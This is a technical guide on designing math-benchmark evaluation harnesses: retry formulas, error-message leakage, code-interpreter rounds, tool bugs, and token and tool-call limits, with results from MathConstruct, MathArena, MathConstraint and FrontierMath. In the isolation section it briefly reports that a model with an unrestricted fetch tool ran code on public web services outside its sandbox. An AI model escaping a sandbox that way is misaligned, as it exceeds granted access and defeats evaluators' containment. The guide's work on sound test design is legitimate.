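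The 34% comes from a small model with a token limit far below what current evaluations allow, so it isn't a forecast for other tests. When Huang and Liu gave the same Qwen drafts to a DeepSeek model, it answered 27.27% correctly from the question alone and 48.48% with the draft. The drafts helped there too, but the higher score partly reflects DeepSeek's own ability.

A model with hidden reasoning has nothing to restate when reprompted if its response broke off before any visible text and the service doesn't pass the earlier reasoning back to it. The model is then in the same position as in the question-only condition, and with a large token allowance it will solve the problem again.

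### How much retries can add

A simple formula shows how quickly reprompts can raise a score. Suppose each response is readable and correct with probability c, unreadable with probability u, and otherwise readable but wrong. The harness reprompts only after an unreadable response, at most r times. The model can be correct at once (probability c), after one unreadable response (uc), after two (u²c), and so on. The expected score is

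c + uc + u²c + … + uʳc = c(1 − uʳ⁺¹)/(1 − u).

With c = 0.45, u = 0.25 and r = 2, the three terms are 45%, 11.25% and 2.8%, which add up to 59.1%. These values are hypothetical, but they give a rise similar to o3-mini's. Most of the gain comes from the first reprompt. With unlimited reprompts, the score would approach c/(1 − u), or 60%. An evaluator would get the same score by dropping the unparseable responses. The 60% figure depends on the same optimistic assumption.

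Reprompts can also reverse a ranking when both models receive them. A model with c = 0.50 and u = 0.05 leads the first model by 5 points on single-shot accuracy. After two reprompts, its accuracy is 52.6% and it trails by more than 6 points.

In practice the chances depend on the problem, but the formula assumes that every retry is an independent draw with the same chances. Suppose half the problems are easy, with c = 0.85 and u = 0.05, and half are hard, with c = 0.05 and u = 0.45. The averages are still 0.45 and 0.25, but two reprompts raise the score only to 48.9%, because most of the unreadable responses are on problems the model rarely solves.

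A retry's chance of success also depends on the earlier response. A model that ignores the box instruction once may ignore it every time, as QwQ's results suggest, and then retries add nothing. But if the model had the right answer and just forgot the box, it will nearly always succeed on the second try, much more often than if the tries were independent. It's therefore safer to measure s, the share of unreadable first responses that end up correct, and calculate the final score as c + us. With the same c and u as before, the final score can vary by 25 points depending on s.

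| Situation | s | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its formatting mistake every time | 0% | 45.0% |
| Recovery at the rate Huang and Liu found with drafts | 34% | 53.5% |
| Two independent retries, as in the formula | 56% | 59.1% |
| Every unreadable response had a finished, correct answer | 100% | 70.0% |

### What an error message can give away

A specific error message helps the model fix its formatting, but it may also contain information about the correct answer. MathConstruct's parser takes the expected type of each entry and the expected list depth from the benchmark's solution. If the model's answer doesn't match them, the error message may include the expected type or depth.

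In MathConstruct, an error message that states the expected format probably reveals little, because the formatting instructions already specify whether to write an integer, a list, a matrix or a fraction, and they include an example. The same parser could do more harm on a benchmark with vaguer prompts. Suppose a problem asks for all positive integers with some property, and the only one is 7. If a model boxes "3, 7" and the harness returns an error saying that it expected a single integer, the error reveals that there is exactly one solution and that the model has to drop one of its two numbers.

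A similar issue arises when a model writes that no solution exists and leaves out the box. A retry message with a request for a number then implies that this answer was wrong. This matters less in MathConstruct, where the task in the prompt is to construct an object. On a benchmark where "no solution" is sometimes correct, the parser should accept it, and the instructions should specify how to write it.

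The evaluator can check each message by asking whether the harness could have generated it from the prompt and the response alone, without the reference answer. "There is no box" and "the matrix contains dots" pass this check. "Expected a list of three numbers" passes only if the prompt specified three numbers.

Some messages pass this check and still act as feedback on correctness. AIME prompts state that the answer is an integer from 0 to 999. If a model boxes 1/3, the harness could return an error message without using the reference answer, but the message would reveal that the model's mathematics was wrong and give it a chance to start again. A careful contestant would have noticed the conflict without help, and the parser can read 1/3, so the harness should mark the answer wrong without offering a retry.

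The decision to reprompt can also leak information if the harness makes it after comparing the response with the reference. The harness should check whether the answer is readable before making that comparison.

### Whether to reprompt every model

Balunović and colleagues recommend giving models parser feedback systematically as mathematical benchmarks become more complex, so that scores reflect what models can do. The case is strongest for a missing box, because the box is there for the evaluator's parser, and someone asking a mathematics question in a chat can read the answer without it. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that tests should resemble the conditions in which people are likely to use a model. Those people can ask again, and so can most software that calls a model.

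The opposing view is that following instructions is part of the skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow clear instructions, and a score that includes reprompts hides that defect. This is a good reason to publish single-shot accuracy alongside the reprompted score, but a weak reason to publish it alone.

A more serious objection is that reprompts can reward a model for not giving a final answer. Under MathConstruct's protocol, a model that can't solve a problem gets a zero and no further chance if it boxes a wrong guess, but up to two more responses, each with a full token allowance, if it boxes nothing. A model that boxes nothing may therefore score higher only because it had more tokens to work with. It would gain little from a reprompt that didn't allow new work, since it would have no earlier answer to restate.

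In a test of mathematical ability, the evaluator should reprompt every model under the same rules, allow the model only to restate its answer, and keep the first response so that the single-shot score can still be computed.

### Recommended wording

The message should state what to output as well as what to avoid. In a preliminary test on 65 problems, Huang and Liu made 390 requests with a 32-token limit and an instruction that let the model continue its derivation. None produced a valid final answer. When they asked for a single line with the final answer and no explanation, all 390 outputs had the right format and the parser could read 389. Raising the limit from 32 to 256 tokens in the main experiment changed no verdicts, so a short limit is enough for a single value. A 10×10 matrix, however, needs several hundred tokens.

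This wording combines MathConstruct's specific error with MathArena's restrictions:

```
The grading software could not read a final answer in your last response.
Reason: {error}

State the final answer you had already reached, in this format:
{original formatting instructions}

Do not continue solving the problem, use tools or change your answer.
If you had not reached an answer, write \boxed{None}.
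```

For constructions, the request can include one more sentence: "If you gave a rule or left out entries, write out every entry that your rule produces." This lets the model complete an answer it has already fully determined. It has to do some arithmetic, but it doesn't have to find anything new.

The harness should fill in the reason in the retry message from a short, fixed list of errors it can detect without the reference answer, such as a missing box, dots in a matrix or two competing answers. It should send the model's whole response back with the message and treat "None" as a wrong answer. If the first response clearly stated one answer and the second gives another, a person should compare the two responses before the new answer counts.

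Evaluators should try the message on a few saved failures from each model before the full run, because small changes in wording can have odd effects. The MathArena team found that the phrase "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and removing the phrase improved the model's score significantly.

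## Letting the model run code and see the results

A code round lets a model do more mathematics, whereas a format reprompt asks it to restate an answer. Evaluators therefore can't treat a gain from code as a corrected measurement error, and they have to decide whether work done with a computer should count toward the score.

### The steps of a code round

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, describe the exchange as a sequence of turns. The model receives a problem x and writes some reasoning y₀ and a program c₀. The harness runs the program and returns its output o₀. The model then writes y₁ and c₁ with x, y₀, c₀ and o₀ all in view, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer. For each round, the harness has to:

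1. find the program in the response, usually by looking for a marked code block
2. run it in an isolated environment, with limits on time and memory
3. capture what it prints, or the error trace if it fails
4. add that text to the conversation and let the model continue

The harness must first extract the code from the response, which carries the same risks as parsing an answer. A response can contain several code blocks, and harnesses differ in which ones they run. MathConstruct's harness runs any block it finds. On one design benchmark, Anthropic now takes the last code block as the submission instead of the first, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

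Isolation protects the evaluator's computer. It also protects the test, since a program with network access could look up the answer. It's easy to leave a gap in the isolation. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could run its own JavaScript on public web services, outside the sandbox.

Suppose a model working on the 10×10 matrix task has found the rule (i − j)² and wants to check the rank before it answers. It writes this program:

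```python
M = [[(i - j)**2 for j in range(10)] for i in range(10)]
print(np.linalg.matrix_rank(M))
```

The program fails, and the harness returns the error trace:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "solution.py", line 2, in <module>
    print(np.linalg.matrix_rank(M))
NameError: name 'np' is not defined
```

The trace shows which line failed and which name was missing. The model adds `import numpy as np` at the top, a repair that involves no mathematics. The second run prints 3, and the model boxes its matrix.

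Other errors lead the model to try a different method. In an exchange printed by Balunović and colleagues, GPT-4o had to find a positive integer n with exactly 60 "close" divisors, meaning divisors between √n and 2√n. Its first program tried every possible divisor of every n below a million, which takes about 500 billion divisions. The harness stopped the program and returned "TimeOutError: exceeded 120.0 seconds timeout." GPT-4o then reasoned that n must have many divisors and wrote a second program that tried only products of powers of the first six primes. This program found 6,985,199,471,250, which is 2 · 3 · 5⁴ · 7² · 11³ · 13⁴ and does have exactly 60 close divisors. The error message showed only that the first program was too slow, so the model had to come up with the better method itself.

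Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trace code-assisted mathematics to two methods from 2023 in which the model wrote its reasoning as a program and an interpreter did the calculation. They cite gains of up to 13.5% on grade-school problems. Other researchers soon interleaved reasoning with tool calls and trained models to choose when to use a tool. More recent methods such as ReTool train a model over several turns with a real interpreter and reward it only if its final answer is right. A model trained this way has already been through many rounds of running code and getting the results before anyone evaluates it.

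### MathConstruct with code

In MathConstruct's code experiment, each model could run Python up to four times per problem. Each program could run for up to one minute in a container with one processor core, 1 GB of memory and no network access. It could use Python's standard library, NumPy, SciPy and SymPy. The harness returned both outputs and error traces under the heading "Code Output", and finally prompted the model for a boxed answer.

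One task was to place 22 rooks on a 22×22 board, one in each row and column, so that no 5×5 square was empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash put the rook of row i in column (a·i mod 22) + 1 and wrote its own search for empty squares. With a = 3, the search found an empty square starting at row 1, column 17. The arrangement also failed with a = 7 but passed with a = 9, and Flash submitted it and got the point. The harness never consulted the benchmark's checker during these rounds, so this wasn't correctness feedback. (Compiler messages from the proof language Lean are a different case, because there the compiler also grades the proof.)

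Balunović and colleagues report that most models roughly doubled their accuracy at about five times the cost, so each correct answer cost about 2.5 times as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than tripled its accuracy, from 5% to 17%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by about half, from 13% to 20%. Flash's lead over Sonnet fell from 8 points to 3.

Flash's 20% was the highest score in the code experiment. Since o3-mini scored 60.5% without code, the experiment evidently left out the strongest reasoning models, and the doubling applies to models that were already weak on this benchmark. Learning to reason at length would have helped those 2024 models far more than a Python interpreter. A model with four code executions also writes more responses than one without, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from running code.

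### Running a program and revising it

Comparing two other MathConstruct agents helps separate the benefit of running a program from the benefit of seeing the result and trying something else. The pure brute-force agent had to write one program that searched naively for a solution, and it could use the output only to write up the final answer. Balunović and colleagues ruled out revision so that the model couldn't switch to a cleverer method. The brute-force inference agent could solve smaller cases first, look for a pattern in the output, and revise its approach up to three times. Both agents' programs could run for two minutes.

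| Setting | GPT-4o, average accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average accuracy | GPT-4o, problems solved in every variation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, problems solved in every variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 3.9% | 5.0% | 1 of 121 | 1 of 121 |
| One naive program, no revision | 7.0% | 9.9% | 2 of 121 | 3 of 121 |
| Small cases first, with revision | 11.9% | 18.2% | 5 of 121 | 7 of 121 |

For both models, about 40% of the total gain came from running a single program, and the other 60% came when the model could also react to the output. The prompt changed too, so the 60% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback: the first agent was told to search naively, while the second was free to generalise. The two effects would be hard to separate completely, because a model can only generalise from small cases if it sees their results.

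When Balunović and colleagues read the first agent's correct solutions, they found that most involved some real reasoning or luck, rather than mindless searching alone. While building the benchmark, they had also used a brute-force agent to find problems that a naive search could solve, and had then adjusted those problems. Code would probably help more on competition problems that nobody had filtered this way.

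### Why the gain depends on the problem and the model

Code execution helped much less in newer results on research-level mathematics. ArXivMath is a MathArena benchmark of questions drawn from the abstracts of recent papers, each with a single final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that code execution improved models by less than 5% in initial experiments on the platform's research questions. The MathArena team decided that this didn't justify the cost and left tools off. The paper gives no results for individual models and doesn't specify whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points. A gain of that size would also be hard to detect. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on ArXivMath's 103 questions, and with four runs per question, MathArena's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points.

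LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists two configurations for the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath and keeps runs with and without tools separate. The two configurations scored 91.3% and 90.8%, with Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort in first place. The edition has 49 questions, so with four runs each, the scores equal 179 and 178 correct answers out of 196. If the configurations differ only in their tools, the tools changed the total by one answer. Scores this high left little room for a larger gain, and the same is true of the easier competitions. GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the 2026 AIME and on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, so no tool could add more than 3 points.

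The usefulness of running code also depends on the question. The rook problem has a definite board that a program can search. One ArXivMath question asks for the largest step size at which an iterative method is guaranteed to converge, as a formula in a constant L that limits how fast the operator can change. A program can't test the method on every operator, but testing some may suggest or rule out a formula. Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming problems, is at the other extreme. MathArena always lets models run code on these problems, and even the cap on tool calls affected scores.

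Outside mathematics, the gain from tools also depends on the task, as two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards show. The July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 report scores with and without tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, and GDP.pdf, a test of working with professional documents. The tools were a container with the files and standard software libraries, plus an image-cropping tool, so these gains aren't due to code alone. The table shows these results next to the two MathConstruct pairs.

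| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathConstruct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17% | +12 |
| MathConstruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 20% | +7 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | +58.0 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 84.8% | +7.3 |
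| GDP.pdf | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% | +2.1 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |

On both of Anthropic's benchmarks, the gain shrinks as the score without tools rises. But the same models that doubled or quadrupled their chart scores gained little or nothing on documents, so a model doesn't gain a fixed amount from tools. The effect on cost also varies. Tools made MathConstruct about five times as expensive, but Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on Chartography with tools at the same or lower cost, because the alternative was much more thinking.

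How a model uses an interpreter also matters. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that models which reason well with code more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backward from the goal. Weaker models split problems into parts just as consistently. When the researchers trained three models on examples of these behaviours, two improved but Qwen3-8B got worse. This is some evidence that the behaviours cause better results, though not for every model.

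If an evaluator compares a model without code to a different, tool-trained model with code, any difference in scores could come from the code or from the model. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), which presents a training method called THINC, therefore also tests the untrained base models with a prompt to use Python. Each attempt has a budget of 32,000 tokens, so a model can't benefit from code simply by writing more.

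### When the code itself fails

*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter way of using code. The researchers wrote each of 85 algebra word problems as a story, as an equation in symbols, and as an equation in words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, taking six hours in total, and the model has to find the distance. In the code condition, the response had to be a Python program between fixed markers, with no other text and no imports, that stored the answer in a named variable. The harness ran the program once and gave the model no chance to repair it.

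The study logged three kinds of failure separately. The examples below are illustrations based on George's trip, whose answer is 360/23 miles.

| Failure | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The response broke the output rules | A correct program that begins with an import line |
| Execution | The program crashed or ran out of time | A program that uses a variable it never defined |
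| Mathematical | The program ran but gave a wrong answer | A program that averages the two speeds and gets 34.5 |

The distinction mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where protocol violations accounted for the majority of errors. This model also almost never boxed its answers for MathArena, so its trouble with output rules appeared in two independent harnesses. The other four models were GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the five computed accurately when their programs ran but often failed to produce a program that ran. A model could probably fix many protocol and execution failures if it were given an error trace and a second attempt, but a working program that gives a wrong answer produces no error trace.

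Code changed average accuracy only slightly. Nath and colleagues compared the two conditions with chi-square tests, using a significance threshold of about 0.0167 to allow for running three tests.

| Form of the problem | Chi-square | p-value | Effect size (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 13.14 | 0.00029 | 0.073 |
| Symbols | 8.44 | 0.0037 | 0.058 |
| Equation in words | 2.63 | 0.105 | 0.032 |

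If both conditions had the same number of responses, their accuracy differed by at most V. Code therefore changed average accuracy by at most about 7 points on stories, 6 on symbolic equations and 3 on equations in words.

The p-values are probably too small. The reported figures imply about 2,500 responses per test, but 85 problems, five models and two conditions make only 850. The data seem to include repeated runs, and the study set the models to give their most likely response every time, so repeats add little information. With 850 responses and the same effect sizes, none of the three differences would pass the significance threshold.

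The condition without code was also unusually restrictive, since models had to give a final answer without showing any working. Writing a program lets a model set out its steps, so even a real gain could come from doing that rather than from running the code. Code made every model slower and raised the cost of each correct answer for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How a faulty tool misleads a model

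A bug in a code tool can change the model's response, because the model bases its next step on the tool's output. An answer parser runs after the response is finished, so a bug there can only make the grade wrong.

MathArena's code tool lets models run Python or C++ with a two-minute limit, and returns the running time along with the output. For a while, the tool always reported C++ running times as close to zero, even for programs that had run for the full two minutes. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how Gemini 3 Pro noticed the odd times and concluded that C++ programs were timing out after less than a second. That was a sensible conclusion from a timeout message and a running time near zero. The model then started launching its C++ programs from inside Python, where the tool reported the time correctly.

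Gemini 3 Pro found a workaround, and models rarely chose C++, so the bug affected only a few outputs. Another model could have drawn the same conclusion and given up on a search that would have succeeded in thirty seconds. Its final answer would then be wrong or missing, and nothing in it would show that the tool was at fault.

The evaluator has to rerun the affected problems, because the model would have written something different if the tool had worked. Rescoring the saved responses, which can fix a parser bug, isn't enough here. The tool is worth testing beforehand, in every language it offers, with a program that prints a known value, one that crashes, one that runs for thirty seconds and one that exceeds the time limit. The evaluator should read the exact messages that a model would receive in each case.

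### Whether a score with code measures the same ability

One MathConstruct task shows why people disagree about letting models run code. The model must find 32 pairs of positive integers x < y for which the cube root of 7x² − 13xy + 7y² equals y − x + 1. Balunović and colleagues compare how o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking approached it without code. Both models replaced y − x with k, worked out that 4k³ − 15k² + 12k + 4 has to be a perfect square, and then tried values of k. o1 found 6, 12, 20 and 30, recognised them as products of consecutive integers, and got a formula for all the pairs. Flash Thinking listed 6, 20, 30, 90 and 1000, skipping several values and including a wrong one. The model found no usable pattern and failed.

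With Python, either model could have finished the task after the substitution. A loop over k from 1 to 1,122 finds all 32 pairs in well under a second, without the model having to notice the pattern. People who think that code changes what the test measures can point to this case, because code would have hidden the difference between the model that recognised the structure and the one that didn't. Human contestants have no computer either, and the MathConstruct team checked that each problem was solvable with pen and paper because it wanted to test reasoning rather than calculation.

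The same example can also support allowing code. Flash Thinking failed partly because it made mistakes while trying values by hand, and few people would want a mathematics benchmark to measure that. The model was already doing a brute-force search, slowly and inaccurately, so taking away the interpreter didn't make it reason more insightfully. Deciding what to compute is also part of mathematics. Balunović and colleagues took this view when they kept the problems that the brute-force inference agent solved, arguing that generalising from small cases is meaningful reasoning. Mathematicians also have computers, so a score with code is closer to how people would use the model.

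Both arguments are right about some problems. On the cube-root problem, code replaces the insight that the task was meant to require. On the close-divisors problem, GPT-4o's program was useless until the model had worked out which numbers to search. The two kinds of score overlap, but neither can replace the other, and they can rank models differently. Anthropic reports a clear example from BenchCAD, which asks models to write code that reproduces three-dimensional parts and scores them from 0 to 1 by how well the shapes overlap. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.366 without tools, slightly behind Claude Mythos 5 at 0.378. With tools, it scored 0.821 and Mythos 5 scored 0.678.

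A benchmark of contest-style reasoning should take its main score from runs without code, since the problems were written for people without computers. The main score should come from runs with code if the benchmark is meant to predict how useful a model will be in mathematical work. Either way, every model in a ranking should be run with the same setting.

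## Setting limits on rounds, tool calls and tokens

Every run has to stop eventually, so the evaluator must limit how many format reprompts and code rounds a model gets, how long each program can run and how many tokens the model can use. The evaluator must also decide whether a run that reaches a limit scores zero or gets a last chance to answer.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial problems, where a model must construct an object such as a graph colouring or report that none exists. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. The table shows some of the limits used in both evaluations next to MathConstruct's.

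| Limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Format reprompts | MathConstruct: 2 per problem | An unreadable answer scores zero |
| Code rounds | MathConstraint: 8 per problem | The harness looks for an answer in the model's last message |
| Time per program | FrontierMath: 30 seconds | The program stops |
| Tokens per response | MathConstraint: 16,384 | The response breaks off |
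| Tokens per problem | FrontierMath: 1,000,000 | The conversation ends |

Limits on turns and tool calls are easy to confuse. In *OfficeTown* (2026), which tests agents on 406 tasks, a turn is one response from the model and can contain several tool calls, so the limit of 48 turns doesn't restrict an agent to 48 calls.

A harness may or may not count formatting mistakes toward the turn limit. The harness in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) counts any response without a valid tool call as a turn, so a model that formats its calls badly has fewer turns for useful work. In a mathematics test, this rule penalises formatting mistakes a second time. It's better to count format reprompts separately from code rounds. One or two reprompts are enough, since the first usually recovers most of what reprompting can recover.

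A token limit can also distort the measured benefit of tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.6% on MathConstraint without tools and 77.5% with them. Without tools, 128 of its 329 runs failed because the response was too long, compared with 4 when it could run code. Part of the 35-point gain may therefore come from the token limit rather than from running code. The limit doesn't seem to have applied equally to every model, because Qwen3.6-Plus averaged more than 51,000 output tokens per problem without tools.

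### Project Euler's limit of 20 tool calls

When the MathArena team built its Project Euler benchmark in September 2025, it allowed 20 tool calls per problem, which was more than enough for every model at the time. A few months later, a user reported that the benchmark was probably underestimating some open models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the team found that open models often came close to the limit. It raised the limit to 200, and DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

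Closed models changed less. The instructions told models to keep to 20 calls, and closed models followed them more closely, so they had presumably been planning their work to fit that limit.

The MathArena team considers the original comparison fair because every model had the same resources. But it concluded that the benchmark should not have been measuring whether a model could solve a problem within 20 tool calls. Few people using a model on a hard problem would stop it after 20 calls. An evaluator could reasonably want to test how well models solve problems with few tool calls, but would then have to choose a tight limit on purpose and say that the score measures this.

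Limits can also change how models rank. Pati and colleagues gave models up to eight code rounds, then recalculated the scores for lower limits, counting a problem as solved only if the model had reached its accepted answer within the limit.

| Code rounds allowed | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 1.5% |
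| 2 | 41.0% | 30.4% | 6.1% | 28.0% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 59.3% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| 8 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 66.6% | 31.9% |

Llama is ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at two rounds but last of all 12 models at eight. Grok leads Sonnet by 11.6 points at four rounds and trails it by 3.9 at eight. The figures for lower limits are probably too low, because the models weren't told how many rounds they had. A model told it had only two might have skipped its exploratory programs. Eight rounds may also have been too few. Four of these five models gained at least 17 points between four rounds and eight, and the harness had to force an answer in 34% of Sonnet's runs.

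The same thing happens outside mathematics. In *DeepStress* (2026), which tests agents that search for information, rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 tool calls.

### FrontierMath's token limit

FrontierMath's token limit has grown a hundredfold since 2024. In November 2024, Poiroux (2024) objected in a chat forum for Lean users that the original limit of 10,000 tokens probably held back OpenAI's o1 models, since OpenAI recommended reserving at least 25,000. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded it, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

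Under the current procedure, the model can reason, run Python and submit its answer through a separate tool. The Python tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model has to import libraries and define variables again each time. The answer is a short Python function that returns the result. Once a run reaches 660,000 tokens, the harness forces the model to use the submission tool in its next message. At 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends, and the model scores zero if it hasn't submitted anything. The prompt explains all of this, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the same rules for the hardest problems.

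A million tokens is less than it sounds, because input counts as well as output. The model rereads the conversation in every round. Suppose each round adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning, code and results, and the harness counts the whole conversation each time the model reads it. After n rounds the total is roughly

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 2,500 × n(n + 1).

This total reaches 680,000 tokens after 16 rounds, when the conversation contains only 80,000 tokens of distinct text. After the forced message, the model uses another 80,000 tokens to read the conversation, which leaves about 240,000, enough for substantial reasoning before it submits.

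For its separate benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives a budget of one million output tokens, with older parts of the conversation condensed when necessary. Text the model rereads doesn't count toward this budget, so a model could run at least 200 rounds of the same size. Two evaluations with a "million-token limit" can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much work they allow.

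The current limit may still be too low for strong models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised the limit on 12 FrontierMath problems from 1 million to 10 million total tokens, and the average score of six models rose by 11.7 ± 11.0 percentage points. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier, while the newer ones generally continued to gain. However, twelve problems is a very small sample, and the protocol was more generous than Epoch's because a model could submit many answers and got credit if any of them was right.

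An evaluator can also set the limit in money. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. A dollar limit is easy to compare with the cost of other ways to solve a problem, and it doesn't favour models that pack more text into each token. But the same limit buys more work when a provider cuts its prices, so comparing later results requires the prices as well as the limit.

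### What forced submission rescues, and what it invites

Forced submission helps when a model has found an answer but hasn't submitted it, perhaps because it was still checking. Without forced submission, the harness would score a solved problem as zero.

The scoring of runs that end without a submission can change which model ranks first. On MathConstraint, GPT-5.5 ended 88 of its 329 runs without calling the submission tool. The harness searched the last message of each for an answer, and 67 of the answers were correct. If every model had scored zero on such runs, GPT-5.5 would have fallen from 80.9% to 60.5%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 70.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 66.0%. Most of the 88 runs probably hadn't reached the limit, since the harness flagged only 4% of GPT-5.5's runs as forced. The model seems to have written its answer as ordinary text instead of calling the tool, and reading that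 text is the same kind of repair as accepting an answer without a box.

A model forced to answer when it runs out of rounds sometimes guesses. On MathConstraint, 30.7% of the problems have no solution, and a model gets full credit for saying so without proof, so it can answer "impossible" every time and be right on nearly a third of the benchmark. FrontierMath gives zero for both wrong and missing answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing there, but a blind guess at a large integer or formula will rarely succeed.

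The evaluator should mark forced answers in the logs and calculate the score with and without them. If the benchmark has only a few possible answers per problem, the evaluator should also compare the success rate of forced answers with that of guessing.

### Limits that come from the service

Some limits come from the company that hosts the model, and the evaluator may not know about them. In its first tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the MathArena team reproduced the model's nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME. But on Apex Shortlist, a set of 48 harder competition problems, the model did poorly and often reached its maximum output length. The team couldn't raise that maximum because the service allowed at most 128,000 tokens.

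The cause was a setting. Other benchmark maintainers advised the team to use a parameter that Anthropic had marked as deprecated, despite an explicit warning in the code against using it. With that parameter, the score improved significantly and the model rarely reached the limit. So when many runs hit a limit, the evaluator should check the model's configuration before paying for more tokens. The problem had not been apparent from the AIME result, which suggests checking a new setup on hard problems as well as easy ones.

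The time limit on the service for GLM, a family of Chinese open models, was harder to notice. Requests passed through a server that closed any connection left idle for several minutes. Difficult problems took longer than that, so the model appeared unresponsive on them. The GLM team recommended streaming, in which the service sends text as the model produces it, and this stopped the disconnections.

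### Repeating requests that failed

*OfficeTown* does not count infrastructure retries as turns, which is the right rule. If a request fails in a run with several code rounds, the harness should resend it with the same conversation, because restarting the problem would give the model a new attempt.

The MathArena team retries failed requests until they succeed. If failures are too frequent, it excludes the model until a more stable service is available, because it has found that excessive retries can move performance in either direction. *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't explain why, but selection by length is a likely reason. Suppose that a service cuts off every long response, that half of a model's responses are long, and that the harness retries until one gets through. Only short responses then count. In these illustrative cases, the measured score is simply the accuracy of the short ones:

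| Case | Long responses correct | Short responses correct | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning solves hard problems | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Long responses are mostly stuck in loops | 10% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

If failures happen at random, retries don't cause this harm. The evaluator can check whether they are random by comparing the failure rates on easy and hard problems, or by looking at how long requests ran before they failed.

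Counting failed requests as wrong answers causes a different error. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated responses, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. A few responses ran past the ten-minute time limit. These problems were worse for newer models, and evaluators usually want to publish results soon after a release.

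Epoch used that rule to show how much the choice of host matters. For its public results, it normally resolves all errors before reporting a score, but it has made exceptions on FrontierMath. The last column below counts every problem lost to errors as solved.

| Model and problem set | Reported score | Problems lost to errors | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 10% | 21 of 290 | about 17% |
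| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 38% | 10 of 290 | about 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 19% | 3 of 48 | 25% |
| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 2% | 8 of 48 | 19% |

For the Gemini models, Epoch retried a failed problem at least ten times before giving up. It sent Grok 4's failed runs straight to scoring because the evaluation was urgent. The true scores are probably much nearer the reported figures than the maximum, since these models solved few of the problems they completed. Still, Grok 4's score of 2% is weak evidence of how it compares with a model that scored 10%.

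Epoch handled DeepSeek-V3.2 better. The host Epoch chose had a very high error rate, so Epoch drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried them until all were complete. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but the retries kept service failures from being counted as wrong answers.

### Choosing a limit

The evaluator should first run a pilot with every model and the hardest kinds of problem, then set the limits far higher than seems necessary. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* originally set limits above what pilot attempts needed on every kind of task except repairing code repositories. About two thirds of the repository attempts then ran out of turns or context, so the study had to add a larger budget, which raised the limit from 24 turns to 250.

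Evaluators can use the saved runs to calculate how many would have reached each lower limit and what the score would have been, as in the MathConstraint recalculation. This requires no new model runs, but it doesn't show how a model would adapt if the prompt stated the limit. If the final prompt will mention the limit, the evaluator should rerun the model with that prompt at a few candidate limits.

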